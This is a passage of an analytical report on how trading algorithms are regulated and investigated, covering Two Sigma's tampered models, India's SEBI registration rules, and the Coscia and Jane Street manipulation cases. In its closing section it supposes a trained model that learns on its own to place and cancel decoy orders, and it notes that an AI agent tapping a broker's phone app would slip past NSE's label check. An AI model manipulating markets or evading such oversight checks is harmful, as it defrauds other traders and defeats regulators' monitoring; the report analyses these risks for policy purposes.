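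The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) describes its separate case against Jian Wu, the employee it accuses of exploiting this. According to the complaint, Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He presented them as making unique forecasts, but his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. As a result, the firm traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, costing certain clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

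Copying a forecast does harm even if the original is good. Suppose a firm gives ten models equal weight, so that its combined forecast is

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀) / 10

If someone changes the tenth model to copy the first, the first model's forecast counts for 20% of the total instead of 10%. The firm then buys too much of whatever that model favors and loses the independent forecast it expected from the tenth.

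Prosecutors also brought criminal charges. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and changed their parameters after the firm had approved them. He received about $23 million for the year, which prosecutors say the scheme inflated. They also accuse him of making further changes to hide the tampering after the firm discovered it. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced these allegations in September 2025.

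Regulation AT would not have covered Two Sigma's trading in shares, which the SEC oversees, but the case is a good test of the regulation's approach. Under the 2015 version, an examiner could have read all the code in the repository and found nothing wrong, because the altered numbers were stored elsewhere. The 2016 version would have included the parameters, but the examiner would still have needed the approved values for comparison and a reason to check these 14 models. A description under Article 17(2) would not have helped either, because Two Sigma believed the models were making separate forecasts.

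Order limits would also have missed the problem. The harm came from holding the wrong mix of investments for almost two years, and each order could have been normal in size and price. Oversight that looks only at orders protects the market and the broker much better than it protects the clients whose money an algorithm invests.

Two Sigma could have caught the changes with simple checks of its own. A program could have compared the parameters in use with the approved ones every night and reported any difference. The firm could also have measured how closely the models' forecasts matched, and investigated if two supposedly independent models suddenly began to agree. Neither check requires anyone to understand how a model makes its forecasts, but someone other than the model's developer has to run them, especially if the developer can also choose the test data.

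The SEC could hold Two Sigma responsible because the firm had known about the weakness and left it in place. The SEC did not have to show that its own staff could have predicted the models' behavior. Its case against Wu, by contrast, depends heavily on internal records because it has to establish what he changed and what he told his employer.

### What each record can establish

An investigator who wants to know why an algorithm made a particular trade needs several kinds of record, and each answers a different question.

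| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The hand-written rules and limits, and the actions available to the program | Which settings and market data it was using at the time |
| Parameters and their change history | Whether the live model was the approved one, and who altered it | Why training produced a particular value |
| Training and test data | What the model could have learned, and whether its tests were fair | What it did in live trading |
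| Logs | What the program received and did, in order | What it would have done with other data or settings |

A simplified version of the AFM's forecasting model illustrates how they fit together. Suppose a program buys if it estimates at least a 60% chance that the price will rise, using two features of the market, *x₁* and *x₂*:

P(rise) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5x₁ + w₂x₂))

The code contains this formula and the 60% threshold, but someone has changed *w₂* from its approved value of −0.9 to −0.3. In the log for 10:14, *x₁* was 2 and *x₂* was 1. The approved value would have given an estimate of about 52%, and the program would not have bought, but the altered value gave about 67%, so the program bought.

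The investigator needs all three records to work this out. The code is the same before and after the change. The log shows that the program bought, but not that it should have waited, and a list of parameters does not show market conditions at 10:14. To identify the person responsible, the investigator also needs a reliable history of changes, preferably one that the developer cannot edit.

The same method works for a neural network with millions of parameters if the firm has kept the exact version, its inputs and any random numbers it used. The investigator can rerun the decision, change one input at a time and see which changes make the order disappear. This shows what the decision depended on, although it may not explain why the network learned to behave that way.

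Training data matters more for that last question. If a model learned to place and cancel orders in a manipulative pattern, its code might contain nothing suspicious. The training data and the goal the developers set could show whether they rewarded the pattern, or saw it in tests and released the model anyway. The CFTC's 2016 definition of source code did not list training data, and its examples suggest that the agency was thinking mainly of programs whose rules people had written.

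## Registering and labelling algorithms: India's rules for retail traders

An investigator can ask for code, settings and logs only after finding out which algorithm sent an order. India tries to make algorithms identifiable before trading starts. Since April 1, 2026, it has required all stockbrokers to get an exchange's approval for each algorithm they offer to retail investors and to label every order an algorithm sends.

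SEBI, India's securities regulator, set out the framework in a circular of February 4, 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. Institutions could already trade by algorithm through direct market access, and retail investors increasingly wanted to do the same. Many used an application programming interface (API), which lets a client's program send orders to the broker. India had required exchange permission and algorithm identifiers for years, but the legal site TaxTMI notes that unregistered vendors were selling to retail investors, which exposed gaps in enforcement. SEBI's framework registers the algorithms themselves, whereas the abandoned US plan would have registered trading firms.

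### The broker and the algorithm provider

An algorithm provider is a company that supplies trading algorithms to a broker's clients. SEBI does not regulate providers as such. It makes the broker the principal and the provider its agent, and the broker alone is therefore responsible for handling complaints about algorithmic trading. The broker may deal only with providers that an exchange has empanelled (put on an approved list), and it must also check each provider itself.

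The US market access rule likewise puts the main duty on the broker. But an Indian broker may have something to gain from a bad strategy, because SEBI allows brokers and providers to share subscription charges and trading commissions. Suppose a strategy makes 40 trades a day and the broker charges ₹20 for each. Over 250 trading days the client pays

40 × 250 × ₹20 = ₹200,000

whether or not the strategy makes money. The broker must disclose all charges and make sure that the arrangement creates no conflict of interest. Disclosure helps the client compare costs, but a broker paid per trade still earns more from a strategy that trades too often.

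According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) from the National Stock Exchange (NSE), every provider's strategy must run on the broker's own servers, so that the broker controls the risk checks and the data stays confidential. If something goes wrong, the broker can stop the program without having to reach the provider.

### Labels, connections and the ten-order threshold

The exchange assigns each registered algorithm a unique identifier, which every order from that algorithm must carry. A provider's algorithm can keep the same identifier at every broker that offers it, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*.

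NSE also uses a 13-digit code to show how each order reached it. For orders from a client's own program, the first 12 digits are all 4s, and NSE's *Corrigendum* (2025) requires the last digit to mark the order as algorithmic. Under NSE's *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), the exchange has since August 2025 rejected any order marked as algorithmic that lacks an algorithm identifier and any order marked as manual that has one.

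This check is easy to run and requires no knowledge of the strategy, but it tests only whether the labels are consistent. A program that pressed the buttons in a broker's ordinary phone app, as some AI agents can, would send orders marked as manual with no algorithm identifier, so they would pass the check.

Investors who write their own algorithms face lighter rules. They have to register an algorithm, through their broker, only if it sends more than ten orders a second. Up to that rate, their orders carry a standard algorithmic label instead of an individual identifier. The broker must reject orders above that rate unless they come from a registered algorithm. An investor may share a registered algorithm only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

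Finsec Law Advisors describe the threshold as ten orders a second per exchange, while the broker Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular* (2025) describes it as ten per segment per exchange, a segment being a market such as shares or derivatives. For someone who trades two segments on two exchanges, the combined threshold is 20 orders a second on the first reading and 40 on the second.

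The threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it is based on speed, not potential harm. NSE's normal session for shares lasts six and a quarter hours, or 22,500 seconds, so an unregistered program could send 225,000 orders in a day. At the same rate, the 349 orders in Citigroup's mistaken basket would have taken 35 seconds. Registration therefore adds little protection for slow programs, and the main safeguard is the broker's limits on the size and value of orders.

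SEBI also sets security rules for how clients connect to their brokers. It bans open APIs, which anyone could connect to. Each client needs an individual key, and the broker accepts orders only from a static IP address (one that stays the same from day to day) that it has approved in advance. Clients must prove their identity in two ways to log in, and the broker must end all sessions every day. According to Finsec Law Advisors, a client can change the address at most once a calendar week and can share it only with family.

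A thief who stole a client's key would therefore also have to send orders from the client's address. The rules offer much less protection against someone who has taken over the client's computer. The key and address identify the account and the connection, but not the program sending the orders, which the client could replace without changing either.

### White-box and black-box algorithms

SEBI sorts algorithms by whether their users know the logic. Users of a white-box algorithm can see, understand and reproduce its logic. SEBI puts execution algorithms in this group, and exchanges can register them on a fast track. Users of a black-box algorithm do not know its logic and cannot reproduce it.

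This differs from the usual meaning of "black box" in discussions of AI. Consider a strategy that buys a share whenever its average price over the past 10 days rises above its average over the past 50:

(1/10) × Σ₁₀ p > (1/50) × Σ₅₀ p

Anyone can understand this rule, but the algorithm is a black box under SEBI's definition if the provider keeps the rule secret. A neural network with published weights is harder to classify, because users could replicate it exactly without understanding it. It would be a white box under SEBI's main text, which requires the logic to be "disclosed and replicable", but a black box under a footnote, which requires the logic to be "understandable to users". The footnote seems the better guide, because a client with a million published weights still has to trust the provider.

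The provider of a black-box algorithm must register with SEBI as a research analyst, the Indian license for people who publish research and recommendations on securities. This makes sense because a client who follows secret rules is in effect relying on somebody's investment advice. SEBI does not ask to read the code, but the provider must keep a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchanges that it has done so.

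### One black-box strategy from approval to complaint

Suppose a company in Pune has a secret strategy for trading the shares of 50 large companies. It first registers as a research analyst and applies to NSE for empanelment. In its application, it must declare any cyberattack or serious technical incident in the past three years. NSE accepts this declaration on the company's letterhead, without an auditor's confirmation.

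NSE approves providers for specific types of algorithm. It provisionally accepted Simply Algo Fintech for white-box algorithms only (*Algo Provider*, NSE, 2025), but accepted Modern Algos for both white-box and black-box algorithms (*Algo Provider*, NSE, 2026). The Pune company needs approval for black-box algorithms. It cannot avoid this by supplying its strategy through another provider's platform, because NSE requires any analyst who wants to offer a black-box algorithm to become a provider itself.

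The company then writes its research report, and a broker applies to the exchange for permission to offer the strategy. SEBI requires exchanges to have a standard testing procedure and to test every algorithm in simulation. It also tells exchanges to protect retail strategies with measures such as non-disclosure agreements and encrypted submissions, so an exchange may well receive some details of the logic. After approving the strategy, the exchange issues the identifier.

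Suppose 4,000 clients, spread evenly across eight brokers, sign up. One morning the strategy buys each of them 100 shares of the same company at ₹1,000 a share. Each order is worth only ₹100,000 and passes every size limit, but together they come to 400,000 shares, worth ₹400 million. Each broker sees only an eighth of this. The exchange can add up all the orders with the same identifier and recognize that they came from a single decision, which would be difficult if it knew only the clients' names.

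If the strategy malfunctions, the exchange can use its kill function on that identifier to stop the strategy at all eight brokers without affecting their other clients. SEBI expects this function to halt trading automatically under preset conditions. However, if the strategy was due to sell the shares by the end of the day, 4,000 people would then have to sell them manually.

NSE also bars algorithms from sending market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, so each of the strategy's orders must state a price limit.

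After six months, the company decides that the strategy should sell a share after a 3% loss instead of a 5% loss. Brokers need the exchange's approval for any change to an approved algorithm. If the logic of a black box changes, the provider must also register it as a new algorithm and keep a new research report. An investigator can then separate the trades made before the change from those made after it. This would have been useful at Two Sigma if its employee had declared his changes.

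The drawback of re-registration is delay. CFA Society India, a body of investment professionals, objected in its comments on the consultation paper for the draft rules (2025) that re-registration lengthens the time between developing an algorithm and using it. The delay matters most when an algorithm needs repair. If the company finds that its program misreads dividends as falls in price, it has to either suspend the strategy or let clients keep using the faulty version until the exchange approves the new one. A fast track for narrow corrections would help, but SEBI's circular mentions one only for certain types of algorithm, such as execution algorithms.

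Finally, a client loses ₹200,000 and complains to the broker. The identifier shows which version placed the orders, the broker's servers should have a record of what the program did, and the research report describes what it was meant to do. The client has a strong case if the strategy bought shares outside the 50 companies in the report, and a much weaker one if it followed the report and lost money. The circular does not specify when a client should receive compensation. If the report is vague, comparing it with the program's record would be nearly useless.

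### The first eight months

SEBI planned to apply the framework from August 2025 but delayed it after brokers and vendors asked for more time. SEBI (2025) then let unprepared brokers wait until April 2026 if they met a series of deadlines for registering products and joining a test session. From January 5, 2026, brokers that had missed the deadlines could not take on new retail clients for trading through APIs. This gave brokers a strong incentive to meet the deadlines, because slow ones would lose new business immediately, without an investigation.

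Brokers have since begun to advertise registered strategies. In October 2026 Bajaj Broking (2026) launched a platform with "ready-made, exchange-registered strategies" and tools for building others.

The most informative evidence so far is a warning that NSE issued on November 20. According to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026), the exchange told brokers and providers not to misuse static IP access by classifying ordinary retail investors as "tech-savvy", a category only for people who use programming knowledge to develop their own algorithms. NSE did not publish a number of cases, but the rules treat the two groups differently, which creates a clear incentive to misclassify investors.

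| | Client using a provider's algorithm | "Tech-savvy" client using a self-built one |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the algorithm | Always | Only above ten orders a second |
| Where it runs | On the broker's server | On the client's own system |
| Monthly mock trading sessions | Required | Not required of the client |
| Losses caused by the algorithm's logic | The broker handles the complaint | The client waives the exchange's grievance process |

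Suppose a vendor sells an unregistered program to 1,000 people, and their broker records all of them as tech-savvy. If each copy sends five orders a second, the exchange receives 5,000 orders a second from one algorithm, and no individual identifier connects them. The clients also lose a route for complaints because they are treated as having written the program, even though they have never read its code.

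The penalty seems too small to prevent this. A broker must obtain a signed undertaking from the client confirming eligibility and accepting the waiver. A broker that fails to get one pays ₹5,000 (about $55) per client, up to ₹100,000. Akila News (2026), a Gujarati news site, reports that this cap applies to a first violation. A broker reaches the cap at 20 clients, so one with 1,000 missing undertakings would pay only ₹100 for each. The penalty is also for missing paperwork, so a broker could avoid it by persuading ordinary clients to sign a false statement. NSE would do better to look for many "self-built" programs that send the same orders at the same time.

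It is still hard to judge whether retail investors are safer. Under the existing rules, exchanges report to SEBI on algorithmic trading volumes, complaints and their action against dysfunctional algorithms. In a June consultation paper, SEBI (2026) proposed that exchanges publish these details on their websites and send the report to their own technology committees instead of to SEBI. Publication would let outsiders see whether complaints fall, but it seems unwise for the regulator to stop receiving the report directly.

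### How Europe, China and the United States do it

European firms assign their own identification codes to algorithms. Under EU rules, order records have separate fields for the algorithm that made an investment decision and the one that executed it. A firm must use each code consistently and give different algorithms different codes, but it does not need anyone's approval for the algorithm. Assigning codes this way is quick and works well for a firm that keeps a good inventory. The weakness is that the firm decides where one algorithm ends and another begins.

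China collects information about the trader as well. Under rules that the China Securities Regulatory Commission adopted in 2024, investors must file a report before they begin program trading. The report covers their accounts, the size and source of their funds, any borrowing, the type of strategy, the software and its developer, and the maximum rate and daily number of orders. High-frequency traders, whom the exchanges define as those with at least 300 orders and cancellations a second or 20,000 a day in one account, must provide more, including a test report and an emergency plan. The daily threshold is sensible because it also catches slower programs that run all day. A regulator could also use the borrowing details to see that many traders may have to sell at once, which it cannot learn from labels on orders.

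In the United States, FINRA registers the people responsible for algorithms. Since 2017, anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares has had to register as a securities trader and pass an exam. The same applies to those who supervise this work day to day. The exam can teach developers what spoofing is, so that they cannot plead ignorance, and FINRA can bar a registered person from the industry. But the exam does not test anyone's program, and the rule does not give the exchange a label for each order. Combining FINRA's registration with an identifier like India's would link a strange order to both a program and a responsible person.

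### What registration can and cannot establish

Registration is most useful for attribution. When an exchange sees a harmful pattern, it can find the algorithm, the broker and the provider in minutes, provided the labels are accurate. This is an advantage over a record that identifies only the account. But registration does not show why the algorithm traded as it did. In SEBI's manipulation case against the trading firm Jane Street, for example, the dispute is about the purpose of the trades, not who made them.

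A register also gives the regulator a rough count of algorithms, though India's count is likely to be distorted. A provider that changes the logic of a black box 12 times will have registered 13 algorithms for what customers consider one product, while thousands of self-built programs may never appear individually. The register is therefore a better guide to which companies sell algorithms than to how many different strategies are in use.

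The power to exclude may matter more than either. An exchange can switch off an identifier, remove a provider from its list or stop a broker from adding clients. But exclusion works only if the trader cannot easily return under another label, and misusing the tech-savvy category is one way to return.

Approval is much weaker evidence that an algorithm is safe. India requires more outside testing than Europe, but its rule on mock sessions has applied to user accounts approved for algorithmic trading rather than to each algorithm. An account that ran three strategies could presumably have taken part with only one. SEBI's June paper proposed that every approved algorithm and its servers take part, even if nothing has changed. NSE exempts self-coders on the grounds that they bear their own losses and that the broker handles risk, but this reasoning leaves out the harm their programs could do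 to other traders.

Approval also does not show that an algorithm will make money, though customers may think so if they see a phrase like "exchange-registered". Exchanges could require brokers to state next to the phrase that registration is not a judgment of the strategy's quality.

These rules are a poor fit for a system that rewrites its own strategy. Suppose a provider's AI system studies the market every evening and writes new trading rules for the next day. If each new set counts as a change in logic, the provider needs about 250 registrations and 250 research reports a year, which would effectively ban the product. The provider could try to register the AI system itself as the algorithm. The system would then trade differently each day under the same identifier, and a test in April would reveal little about how it trades in October.

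A workable compromise would be to register the whole system with fixed limits on what and how much it may trade, and to have the broker's server automatically save and number each day's rules. An investigator could then find the exact version of the rules that produced any order. The exchange would still have to run its own tests often enough to notice if the system had become dangerous.

The current rules are far looser for someone who builds such a system at home. A system that places fewer than ten orders a second needs no registration, so it could rewrite itself every night without anyone's approval. The tech-savvy category requires "programming knowledge", and it is unclear whether asking an AI model to write the code counts. SEBI may address such systems in its guidelines on AI, which its chairman said in October were being finalized. According to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance,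 AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026), they will include standards of accountability, kill switches and human oversight.

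## How manipulation by an algorithm is proved: Coscia and Jane Street

Whether an order was manipulative usually depends on its purpose, which an identifier like India's does not show. Investigators have to infer the purpose from the trader's other orders, the market's reaction and anything the people involved wrote or said. In the American case against the futures trader Michael Coscia, the programmer of his trading software testified about what it was designed to do. SEBI's case against Jane Street rests mainly on records of the firm's trades.

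### Rebuilding the trading from order records

Exchanges record each new order, change, cancellation and trade, with the time and a code identifying the trader. An investigator can sort these records by time and rebuild the order book, the list of orders waiting to trade, as it stood at any moment. The investigator can then check whether one trader's orders regularly came just before price moves that the trader profited from.

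Since honest traders cancel many orders too, it helps to compare orders of different sizes:

R = (share of small orders that trade) / (share of large orders that trade)

A market maker that cancels 98% of its orders, whatever their size, has an *R* of 1. A spoofer uses large orders to move the price and small ones to profit from the move, so its *R* is much higher. But a trader who isn't spoofing can also have a high *R*, for example if it places its large orders far from the current price and seldom trades on them.

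Trading firms look for such patterns in their own orders first, although the FCA found that some had only a few people to review a large volume of alerts. A single firm or exchange may see only part of the pattern, since a manipulator can place the large orders on one exchange and the small ones on another. US regulators once had to piece together records from different markets, which was slow and error-prone, according to the SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In 2012 the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail.

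The database now works, but its cost has risen from an estimated $55.8 million to over $248 million, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* (2026). FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that an appeals court struck down the SEC's earlier funding model in July 2025, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule that created the audit trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would run the database itself, depending on Congress for the money, and exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Investigators would therefore keep their data. Comments are due by January 25, 2027.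 In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), expected the transition to last until late 2027.

The proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. The clocks of two compliant firms could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is a long time in high-frequency trading, and an investigator might not be able to tell which firm acted first.

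The audit trail also covers only shares and options, so it would not have contained the trades in the Coscia case, which were all in futures.

### What Coscia's programs did

In 2011 Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Coscia used them for about ten weeks on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Intercontinental Exchange. Judge Kenneth Ripple's appeal court opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures.

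Coscia's software first offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These made demand look strong, and the five contracts sold at 32755. The software then did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large orders to sell, totalling 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. The price fell, the small order traded, and the software immediately cancelled the large orders.

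Coscia sold at 32755 and bought back at 32750, the smallest price difference the exchange allowed. The round took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and earned $1.4 million, or at most about $70 a round. The traders on the other side lost money in similarly small amounts. A witness from the trading firm Citadel described losing $480 in 400 milliseconds.

### How the court inferred intent

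Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Prosecutors therefore had to prove what Coscia intended when he placed his large orders. Much of their evidence came from order records.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
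| Orders that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia's ratio *R* was about 445 on the first exchange and about 100 on the second. He also accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange during the two months he used the software there. The exchange's compliance director testified that traders usually send orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at a single rate.

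Park explained that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders when a short time had passed, when the small order had traded completely, or when part of a large order had traded. The last condition is the most damaging evidence. Someone who really wants to buy 50 contracts has no obvious reason to cancel the order because the first few have traded.

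Coscia replied that his large orders were real because anyone could trade with them, and some traders did. He had noticed that people traded more when one side of the market was larger than the other, and built a program to take advantage of this. When CFTC lawyers asked why the program cancelled only the large orders to avoid trading, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that cancelling them reduced his risk. It did, but not placing them would have reduced his risk further.

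His lawyers also argued that the spoofing law was too vague, since other high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Ripple distinguished spoofing from lawful orders that traders often cancel. A fill-or-kill order, for instance, is canceled unless it trades immediately and in full, but the trader wants it to trade. Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading.

The jury convicted Coscia on all counts, including commodities fraud, in 2015, and the judge later sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. It asked whether a rational jury could have convicted him on all the evidence, and found that one "easily" could. It did not decide whether the statistics alone would have been enough. Of the six pieces of evidence that Ripple listed on the spoofing charge, four came from order records and two from Park. The records clearly showed what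 the software did, and Park connected that behavior to something Coscia had asked for.

### SEBI's case against Jane Street

Jane Street is a New York firm that trades with its own money. On July 3, 2025, SEBI accused four Jane Street companies of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the 105-page interim order. SEBI has not made a final finding, and Jane Street denies manipulation.

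SEBI started looking into Jane Street because of a lawsuit, not a surveillance alert. In April 2024 the press reported that Jane Street was suing over the alleged theft of a secret strategy for trading Indian options. SEBI examined the firm's trading and later selected 18 days for close analysis, 17 of which were among its most profitable days in Bank Nifty options.

These options are contracts whose value depends on the index. A call gains value when the index rises, and a put gains value when it falls. The index's closing level on the day an option expires determines what the option pays. Trading in the options was much larger than trading in the shares. On January 17, 2024, it was 353 times as large, after SEBI adjusted the figures to make them comparable. SEBI's theory is that a trader could influence the index by trading the shares and make much more on the options than the share trades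 cost.

SEBI describes two phases of trading that day.

| | Morning, 9:15 to 11:47 | Afternoon, 11:49 to 3:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures on them | Jane Street bought ₹43.7 billion, aggressively enough to support prices | It sold nearly all of them, aggressively enough to push prices down |
| Index options | It built a position equivalent to ₹321 billion that would gain if the index fell | It closed part of the position at a profit and let the rest expire |

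If the index fell 1%, the options exposure of roughly ₹321 billion would gain about ₹3.2 billion, and the ₹43.7 billion of shares and futures would lose about ₹0.4 billion. The net gain would be about ₹2.8 billion, although the options exposure changes as the index moves. Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options that day was ₹7.35 billion, its highest in the period SEBI examined.

SEBI alleges that the firm used this method on 15 of the 18 days. On the other three it allegedly used "extended marking the close", which means placing large orders late in the day to influence the closing price. In February 2025 NSE, on SEBI's instructions, warned the firm to avoid such trading patterns and very large positions. SEBI alleges that Jane Street marked the close on three more days that May, this time to influence the broader Nifty index. If SEBI can prove this, the firm will find it harder to argue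 that it did not realize how its trading looked.

SEBI temporarily barred the four companies from the market and impounded ₹48.4 billion ($570 million at the time), according to Fortune (2025). It did not subtract the losses on shares and futures from this amount, because it considered them a cost of the alleged scheme, as Informist Media reports. Jane Street deposited the money on July 14, and SEBI lifted the trading ban a week later, according to ECGI (2025). An order not to engage in manipulation remained in force.

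An interim order lets a regulator act quickly. SEBI stopped the trading less than two months after the last trading days it objected to, whereas Coscia was convicted four years after his trades. But Jane Street has been without the money for more than a year, and there is still no final decision on whether it did anything wrong.

### Arbitrage or manipulation

Jane Street has described the trades as basic index arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference between the price of an index's shares and the price implied by its options. Suppose a call and a put with the same exercise price *K* cost *C* and *P*. On the day they expire, they imply an index level of about

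K + C − P

If *K* is 46,500, the call costs 300, and the put costs 200, then the implied level is 46,600. A trader who can buy the shares at an index level of 46,550 can sell the call, buy the put, and earn 50 points wherever the index closes. This kind of trading is legitimate and helps keep prices consistent across markets.

The morning trades that SEBI describes were in the right direction for such an arbitrage, since Jane Street bought shares, bought puts and sold calls. But the shares and futures amounted to only about 14% of the options position, so most of the profit depended on the index falling. This mismatch is probably SEBI's best evidence against the arbitrage explanation.

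Buying shares while betting on a falling index does not prove manipulation, because a firm may lawfully make that bet and do part of an arbitrage at the same time. SEBI has to show that Jane Street bought the shares to affect the index and improve the terms of its bet.

SEBI measures price impact to try to show that Jane Street manipulated the market. It compares the price of each trade with the price of the one before, then adds up the differences separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. For ICICI Bank shares on the morning of January 17, Jane Street's purchases had an impact of +₹1,652.85, and the rest of the market had an impact of −₹1,659.30. Over the same period the share price fell by only ₹6.45, from ₹994.20 to ₹987.75.

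An impact larger than the share price is a reason to doubt the measure. Suppose buyers offer ₹100.00 for a share and sellers ask ₹100.05. One firm buys a share at ₹100.05, someone else sells one at ₹100.00, and this happens 1,000 times. SEBI's method would find that the firm pushed the price up by ₹50 and the others pushed it down by ₹50, even though the price never moved. The method provides good evidence that Jane Street was an aggressive buyer, but it greatly exaggerates how far the firm moved the price.

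The first eight minutes of trading provide more persuasive evidence. During that time, Jane Street bought ₹5.7 billion of shares and futures in the six largest banks, and the index rose by about 600 points. But the index had just opened sharply lower after disappointing results from one bank, so it might have recovered somewhat anyway. A better test would compare price changes after Jane Street's purchases with those after similar purchases by traders who held no options.

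SEBI's choice of days also calls for some caution. It started with the 30 days on which Jane Street made the most money from Bank Nifty options, and such a sample will contain many successful bets even if the firm manipulated nothing. SEBI acknowledges that profits are not evidence of illegality, but it would still help to know how often the firm traded the same way and lost.

Jane Street argues that the shares rose or fell regardless of its trading, and sometimes rose while it was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It also told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that earlier surveillance reports had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). If that is right, trained analysts have reached opposite conclusions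 about the same firm's trading.

The appeal has been mostly about access to records. Jane Street wants order logs with times, prices, quantities and the names of the traders on the other side. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). SEBI argues that it has already provided everything it relied on, and that the names are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. Its point about the names is reasonable, but nobody can check its price-impact figures without the full sequence of trades, so Jane Street has a good claim to the other data.

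The tribunal reserved its decision on October 21, 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and SEBI said its investigation was continuing. Earlier that month, Jane Street had not resumed trading in India. Even if the logs are handed over, they may not establish why Jane Street bought the shares. An internal message explaining the purchases, or the instructions its traders gave their programs, would probably be more useful.

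SEBI applied a similar theory in September 2026, when it accused two related Indian entities of distorting prices with futures trades to profit from options on smaller shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### Intent and effect

How much intent matters depends on the law. For spoofing, American prosecutors must prove that a person intended to cancel the order. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness, meaning disregard of an obvious danger, is not enough. The general fraud rules for securities and futures usually cover reckless deception too, but they still depend on somebody's state of mind.

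The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. Under Article 12, which mentions algorithmic and high-frequency trading, a firm can commit manipulation by placing orders that give, or are likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. An authority can therefore fine a firm without proving that anyone meant to mislead the market. However, EU law does not require member states to make manipulation a crime unless it is serious and intentional.

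Purpose still matters in Europe, because a firm has a defense if it can show that it traded for legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Without this defense, a fund that cancels a large order because of unexpected news could be punished for giving other traders a false impression of demand, which would be absurd. The difference is that the firm has to justify its trading, which it can usually do more easily than a regulator can disprove its reasons.

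India's rules are somewhere in between. They define fraud to include conduct "whether in a deceitful manner or not", but only if it is meant to induce someone to trade. SEBI may not need a confession or testimony from a programmer like Park, but it needs a convincing account of why Jane Street bought the shares.

### When nobody intended the pattern

Suppose a firm trains a model to earn as much as possible, and the model learns to place large orders and cancel them just before they trade. Nobody at the firm asked for this. The order records might look exactly like Coscia's, and an investigator could calculate all four statistics from his case. But there would be no witness like Park, because no one described a decoy to a programmer.

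| Basis of liability | What the authority must show | Likely result for this firm |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing law | A person intended to cancel the orders | No violation unless someone knew of the pattern and let it continue |
| US fraud rules | Intent to deceive, or usually recklessness | A violation if the firm ignored an obvious danger |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Misleading signals, or a likelihood of them | A fine is possible without intent |
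| Failure to supervise | Inadequate testing or monitoring | Depends on the quality of the firm's controls |
| Strict liability | The algorithm caused the harm | The firm pays even if it was careful |

A law based on intent gives firms a reason not to study their models closely. A firm that discovers its model is spoofing has to stop it or risk prosecution, while a firm that never looks can keep the profits and truthfully say that it did not know. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), the legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher argues that laws built around intent do not adequately deter manipulation by algorithms, especially those that learn.

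Under strict liability, a firm would pay for the harm its algorithm caused, however careful it had been. A regulator would not need to explain the model or find a guilty person, and the firm would have a reason to look for harmful patterns. The size of the penalty matters a great deal, because regulators do not detect every case. If a firm gains *G* and the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected penalty equals the gain only if the penalty is

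F = G / p

If regulators detected one in four cases of manipulation, a firm that made $1.4 million, as Coscia did, would have to pay $5.6 million when caught to cancel its expected profit. If it only had to return the $1.4 million, manipulation would still be profitable on average.

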